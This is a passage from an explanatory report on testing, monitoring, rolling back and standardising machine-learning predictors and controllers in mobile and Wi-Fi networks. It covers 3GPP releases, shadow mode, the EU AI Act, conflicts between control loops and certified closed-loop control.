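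The forecast horizon also determines how soon an operator can notice that a model is ageing. In *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026) forecast traffic ten minutes ahead and correct each forecast using the latest error, the sum of past errors and the change in error. If the forecasts are persistently too low, the sum of past errors grows until the correction makes up the difference. This reduced the average error by up to 30% without retraining, on recorded data from Milan with artificially added drift. The correction works because the true value is known ten minutes later. With a 180-day forecast, the operator can't measure the first error for 180 days and may already have built the wrong base station by then.

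### A Wi-Fi controller on a live campus

Huawei has tested a learned controller on working Wi-Fi networks. In *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs*, Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues (2022) describe the controller, a neural network that reassigns radio channels to access points every ten minutes. They trained it in a simulator because trying out bad settings on a live network would have harmed users. Training required over a million decisions, which at that rate would have taken about 19 years on one real network.

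They fitted the simulator to measurements from real networks to make it more realistic. When they then added random errors to the simulated signal strengths, underestimating interference did more harm than overestimating it.

The live tests lasted for months, in one-week batches. Each week, the network ran either the learned controller or the existing method, which sets the channels once a day from a forecast. One test ran on a campus in Nanjing with 30 access points and several thousand devices on a typical day. Because traffic varies from week to week, the researchers compared periods with equal average load. The learned controller reduced the load on the busiest access points and shifted some of it to lightly used ones.

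This result is encouraging, but it does not show that learning caused the improvement. The learned method adjusted the channels every ten minutes and the other method once a day, so a conventional algorithm run every ten minutes might have done as well. The published comparison also covers only how busy the channels were, not the speeds or delays users experienced.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a model makes predictions from live inputs, but no person or program acts on them. The operator records the predictions and later compares them with what happened. Testing a delay predictor this way can reveal faults that no laboratory test includes, such as a router that reports its load in the wrong unit or measurements that arrive too late. The comparison also shows whether the prediction intervals cover as many real delays as they should, and whether the error grows from month to month.

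Shadow mode avoids much of the noise that limited the Puffer trial. Stalls are rare, but every segment has a transmission time, and Puffer collects over a million of these samples a day. Two predictors can also run on the same segments, so differences between viewers affect both equally. Successive predictions on one network are still far from independent, and a test must run until the yearly traffic peak to include it.

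The main weakness of shadow mode is that the existing system still chooses the configuration, so the operator learns the true delay of only that one. The new model might prefer another configuration whose delay it badly underestimates, and shadow mode would never expose the error. Huawei's researchers had the same problem with their historical data, which contained only the channel settings that the earlier algorithm had chosen.

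A further step is to let the model advise people. Iacoboaiea and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's system for cooling data centres. Its first version only gave recommendations to the operators. A later version acted on its own, with rule-based backups and an option to return to human control at any time. Recommendations provide evidence about the model's own choices, but only about the ones engineers are willing to try.

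Shadow mode is just as useful for each retrained model. According to Mehrnia and colleagues, mobile-network standards allow a drop in accuracy to trigger retraining automatically. The cellular results above show that a retrained model can be worse than the old one, so the operator should run both on the same inputs before switching.

### Small first releases and rollback

In a small first release, the model controls a small part of the traffic, such as 1% of users or one region, and the operator can see the consequences of the model's own decisions for the first time. Large, frequent failures show up quickly, but smaller or rarer ones take much longer to detect. It took 39 days of viewing time to show a fivefold increase in stalling with the version of Fugu that did not predict a distribution. Puffer's viewers together produced about 60 days of viewing time each day, so collecting the same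 amount would have taken 65 days in a release to 1% of them and less than a week in a release to 10%.

Random assignment within the same hours gives the fairest comparison, but it requires that one user's treatment does not affect another's. This is roughly true of video viewers on separate connections, but not of neighbouring Wi-Fi access points, which share channels, or of routing, where moving one flow changes the delay of others. In those cases, operators can alternate between methods over time, as Huawei did, preferably in random order and with periods short enough that each method runs on many kinds of day. A release in one region does not reveal effects that arise when every region uses the model, such as the synchronised fallback described earlier.

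Rollback returns the network to an earlier model or method. It limits how long a failure lasts but does not detect one, so it depends on an alarm from another measurement. If the operator checks accuracy once a week, a bad model can run for a week even if the switch takes a second. The old version must also still work with the current software and data formats, and the operator can test this by rolling back periodically.

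An earlier model is a safer replacement if it loses accuracy slowly. On Puffer, a model several months old would have been a good replacement. For the carrier's traffic forecasts, the model from before the lockdown would have been a poor one, and the operator would have needed a simpler method or a manual plan. Restoring an earlier model also cannot undo some decisions, such as spending money on a base station because of a bad forecast.

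To determine whether a model caused an outage, investigators need a record of the inputs, the model version, each prediction and the resulting action. They can run the same inputs through the earlier method. If that method would have chosen the same action, the model probably did not cause the outage, even if its prediction was wrong.

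## What standards, laws and reviews require before deployment

Operators mostly decide whether to run a new model in shadow mode or release it to a few users first. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile network specifications, requires equipment to support testing, monitoring and switching back to the non-AI method. It leaves most error limits, and the decision to switch, to operators and manufacturers. EU law adds duties for some AI systems in networks, but probably not for most predictors of delay or traffic.

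### 3GPP's releases

*AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) divides 3GPP's AI work into two tracks. The management track covers how operators train, test, install and replace models. The radio track covers models that run on the link between a phone and a base station, where conditions can change in a fraction of a second.

| Release | New work on AI models | Status |
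|---|---|---|
| 17 | Managing training and retraining | Complete |
| 18 | Managing testing, installation and use; a study of AI on the radio link | Complete |
| 19 | Radio specifications for beam management, channel prediction and positioning | Core radio work finished in 2025; work on performance and phone conformance continues through 2026 |
| 20 | Models split between the phone and the base station | Scheduled to continue through 2027 |

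The three radio uses in Release 19 all involve prediction or estimation. In beam management, a model uses measurements of some of a base station's narrow beams to predict which beam will serve the phone best. Channel prediction forecasts the state of the radio channel at the next transmission, because ordinary reports arrive only every 40 to 160 ms and soon go out of date. Positioning estimates the phone's location.

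A September 2025 draft of 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* listed the performance part of the radio work as 25% complete, while the core part was due to finish that month. Manufacturers therefore had rules for switching a model on and off before they had agreed how well the model must work.

### Testing before installation

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, publishes 3GPP's main specification for managing AI models, TS 28.105. Its Release 19 version, from October 2025, describes testing as a necessary step after training. But the numbered requirements apply to the management software, which must let an operator request a test and must report the model's performance. The operator sets the pass mark and can ask for retraining if the model misses it.

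The specification names seven performance indicators for tests: accuracy, precision, recall, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and three kinds of average error. Operators can use others. None of the seven measures coverage or calibration, and each summarises the whole test set in one number. The queue model in the first section could pass a test based on them because its average error is 3.6%, even though its error at heavy load is 81%. The specification also allows the function that trained a model to test it.

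The next step is emulation, in which the operator runs the model in an environment that imitates the live network. 3GPP includes this step because even a well-trained model may harm the live network, which differs from the training environment. Emulation is optional, and 3GPP recommends but does not require that software support it. The operator can then install the model or let the software install it automatically under a policy, such as a minimum test score.

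Once a model is in use, the software compares its output with what the network later measures, as often as the operator chooses. If a model makes the network run worse, the operator can turn it off or reinstall an earlier model without interrupting service. 3GPP also recommends keeping a history of each model's outputs and the conditions at the time, such as traffic and time of day, which gives investigators most of the record they need after an outage.

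The rules are stricter for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying out actions. 3GPP wants the operator to limit the settings the model may explore and to have fallback actions ready, such as switching to a conventional method or ending the learning. Release 19 does not support models that keep learning on the live network.

A test report in this scheme gives a model's performance on the test data, but it does not have to include the loads or network sizes at which that performance holds. Operators could add a tested operating range themselves, because the software can register each model with a description and its deployment environment.

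### When a phone's model no longer applies

The radio specifications come closer to an operating range, because they define what happens when a model's conditions no longer hold. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, sets out the procedure for models that run on the phone:

1. The phone tells the base station which AI functions it supports.
2. The base station sends a configuration, which may include an "associated ID", a label that stands for conditions on the network's side.
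3. The phone checks the label, its own internal conditions and whether it has a suitable model, then reports which functions are applicable.
4. If an active function stops being applicable, the phone can report the change but does not switch the function off.
5. The base station should then switch it off.

The split in the last two steps keeps the network in control, but a model can stay active after the phone has found it unsuitable, for a time that depends on how quickly the base station responds. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) identifies timing as missing from the current procedures, since switching and fallback become control decisions once a live signal triggers them.

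3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), the change request for this text, defines an applicable function as one for which the phone is ready to run the model. The definition contains no error limit, so an applicable function may still be inaccurate. Only the phone has access to its internal conditions, and if the base station sends no label, the manufacturer decides how the phone judges applicability. Two phones in the same place could therefore report different applicability, and the operator could not tell which was right without measuring.

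### What monitoring can miss

The base station, or the phone on its instructions, measures how accurate the predictions are. For beams, accuracy is the share of the last N checks in which at least one of the best measured beams was among the top predicted ones. A larger N reduces the chance of wrongly switching off a good model but takes longer to collect. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the operator switches it off when its score falls below 85%. Random variation alone would push the score below that limit about 13% of the time with 20 checks and about 4% of the time with 100. But at one check every 160 ms, 100 checks take 16 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels more than 500 metres.

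Checks also use up some of the capacity that the model was meant to save. A model that measures 8 of 32 beams saves 75% of the measurements, but measuring all 32 beams every tenth time reduces the saving to about 68%. Huang and colleagues list this trade-off among the open problems.

For channel prediction, the score compares the predicted antenna weights w̃ with the correct ones w:

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

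The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Huang and colleagues used it in a simulation of a related task, compressing the phone's channel report. They trained one model for small urban cells and another for large ones, then moved the phone from a small cell to a large one. A controller that switched to the matching model scored about 10% higher than a system that kept the old one.

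The old model's score could still rise after the move, because the channel in large cells is simpler. An alarm triggered by a falling score would then not go off, even though the model was in the wrong environment. A weaker signal can also lower the score of a model that still suits its environment, and replacing that model would not help.

Huang and colleagues note that 3GPP has so far concentrated on monitoring a model's outputs, and they recommend monitoring its inputs as well. The two kinds of monitoring should complement each other, since the cellular forecasts in the previous section failed on inputs that looked ordinary. The simulation was an easy test, however, because it had only two environments and a model ready for each.

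Models split between two devices are harder to monitor. In Release 20, the phone compresses its channel report with one neural network, and the base station reconstructs it with another, possibly from a different manufacturer. The phone does not have the reconstruction, so it cannot check it without a copy of the base station's more complex network. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) describes planned work that includes a handshake to pair the two models and procedures for switching and fallback.

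### O-RAN and ITU-T

The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes specifications for radio networks built from different suppliers' parts. Its AI guidance calls for some offline training for every model, including those that later learn in service, and does not allow a completely untrained model on the network. A model trained in a poor simulator would still satisfy this guidance.

ITU-T, the telecoms standards arm of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, describes a machine-learning sandbox, a separate environment in which operators train and test models and study their effects before using them on a live network. ITU-T introduced the sandbox in Recommendation Y.3172 (2019) and set out a framework for it in Y.3181 (2022). ITU-T recommendations are voluntary, and using a sandbox does not by itself determine how many tests are enough or how much error is acceptable.

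### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, including public communications networks. The Act's explanatory text defines a safety component as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

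A neural network that predicts delay for a routing program probably falls outside this definition, because its purpose is to improve performance. A model that decides when to shut down overheating equipment is much more likely to fall within it. Operators will have to judge the cases in between, such as a predictor that helps keep emergency calls connected.

The duties for systems that qualify resemble parts of the certificate that Suárez-Varela and colleagues proposed. The provider must choose measures and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The instructions must state the accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The system must also be robust to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The Act sets no numerical error limit. For infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity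 assessment without an outside body.

The EU has postponed all these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of AI in network control, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe the framework as a cycle of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. They point out that such frameworks mainly concern individual AI systems, whereas a network may have several controllers acting on the same equipment.

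### Two models in range, one bad result

Suppose a base station has two carriers (blocks of radio spectrum) of 100 Mb/s each, and together they carry 60 Mb/s. An energy controller wants to switch one carrier off. At the same moment, a traffic controller wants to move 30 Mb/s here from a crowded neighbour. Each asks its own delay predictor, and tests have shown that both predictors are accurate up to 70% load. If each carrier behaves like the M/M/1 queue, the results are:

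| Action | Load on each active carrier | Mean delay (service times) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 1.4 |
| Switch off one carrier | 60% | 2.5 |
| Accept the neighbour's traffic | 45% | 1.8 |
| Both | 90% | 10.0 |

Each prediction is correct for its own action and both inputs are in range, so a range check on each model would approve both actions. Together, the actions put the carrier at a load that neither prediction accounts for. If a coordinator handled the requests one at a time and updated the state before the second, the second predictor's input would be a load of 90%, and the check would reject it.

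3GPP has a specification for such cases, published as ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025). It distinguishes four kinds of conflict between control loops:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One loop switches off a cell whose load another loop is measuring |
| Trigger time | Energy saving starts just after another loop has measured handovers, so those measurements are out of date |
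| Action | Two loops set the same parameter to opposing values |
| Metric value | An energy-saving loop worsens the handover figures that another loop has to improve |

Some conflicts remain even when loops take turns, and someone has to decide which target matters more. In one of the specification's examples, two loops adjust the setting that determines how readily phones move to a neighbouring cell. One loop raises it to keep failed handovers below 2%, and the other lowers it to keep the load below 80%. Each waits for the other's change to take effect and then reverses it, so the value can swing back and forth indefinitely, even if it stays within both models' ranges.

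The specification recommends support for a coordinator that gives each loop its own scope, for instance one that doesn't overlap with the others. According to a draft correction by 3GPP, the rules may come from the operator or depend on the implementation. If nobody knows in advance which cells an action will affect, the loop taking the action announces it and the time within which its effects should appear. The affected loops then grade the effect, for example from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (good), and the loop that took the action can undo it, though users may already have been harmed by then.

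Belter and Głąbowski conclude in their September 2026 review that no unified mechanism checks whether different AI control loops remain compatible while a network is running. The review covers O-RAN, digital twins, AI agents and the older technique of pairing a complex controller with a simple safety controller. In O-RAN networks, independently developed control applications can affect the same radio settings. Belter and Głąbowski find that these conflicts are mostly handled by rules, which may block some actions or undo a configuration change after performance has dropped.

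One proposed remedy is to attach assumptions to every decision. An energy controller's request to switch off a carrier would come with the conditions that demand stays below a threshold and that no other control loop needs the carrier. If a traffic forecast then violates these conditions, an assurance layer re-examines the request and may, for instance, reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The layer can record the conditions and check whether they still hold without inspecting the neural network.

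This would catch the conflict in the example above if the recorded conditions include the right quantities. The review presents an initial design without an experiment. The check may also be too slow, because it has to fit within the 10 ms to 1 second timescale of O-RAN's faster controller.

### Certifying the action instead of the model

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) proposes checking each action just before the network carries it out. Any program, including a badly trained neural network, may suggest an action. A separate certified component then enforces limits, such as a maximum queue or a minimum service rate, and the network carries out only what that component returns.

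The guarantee depends on assumptions about arriving traffic, the state of the queues and how closely the equipment matches its promised service. If traffic flows in one direction through a chain of devices, the limit on one device's outgoing traffic can serve as the limit on the next device's incoming traffic. Loops need an extra condition, because a burst can return to where it started. If one device in a loop passes on 50% of any extra burst and the next passes on 80%, each trip leaves 40% of the burst, so it dies away. If they passed on 90% and 120%, the burst would grow by 8% on every trip, and no such limit would hold.

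The approach worked in tests with poor suggestions, delayed measurements and overload, and certification took milliseconds. The tests ran in an emulated system that tracked traffic byte by byte, so it is still unknown whether real schedulers deliver the promised service. The method enforces only the limits that someone has written down, and it can keep a queue short after a bad prediction without making the prediction accurate.

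### Does anyone certify operating ranges?

No standards body or regulator appears to issue a certificate like the one that Suárez-Varela and colleagues proposed. 3GPP's tests end in a report to the operator, and under the AI Act the provider of an infrastructure system does its own assessment. The phone conformance tests for Release 19 may come closest, but passing a test under set conditions does not establish the whole range in which a model works.

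The best argument for certificates is that operators buying a model today have little basis for comparing suppliers. Each supplier can choose its own test data, so an average error of 5% from one may not mean the same as 5% from another. A certificate would give the operating range, error limit and confidence in a common form, and a program could check the range before each use. Independent testing would also remove the supplier's incentive to choose easy cases.

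Trust is a weaker argument, because there is little evidence about what operators want. Almasan and colleagues warn of operators' distrust, and their warning draws on some industry experience because staff at Telefónica and Rakuten Mobile co-wrote it, but it is not based on a survey. Researchers could usefully survey the engineers who approve changes to live networks about whether a certificate would change their decisions and what error limit they would need.

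The most practical objection is the testing time. In the worked example of a controlled test, the final passing runs alone (368 general cases and 59 with a failed link) would take about three days on the testbed. That is reasonable for a delay predictor that changes once a year, but a traffic forecaster that the operator retrains every week would occupy the testbed almost half the time, and each certificate would expire within days. Certifying the retraining procedure instead would take less work, but the same procedure can produce a worse model, as happened with the cellular forecasts.

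A certificate could also give false confidence, because it would cover only one model on the networks and equipment tested. The two controllers above caused an overload even though both predictions were correct. Operators could reduce this risk by including the other active controllers in the test, as 3GPP already allows for groups of models that work together. They would have to repeat the test whenever any of the controllers changed, even if the certified model had not.
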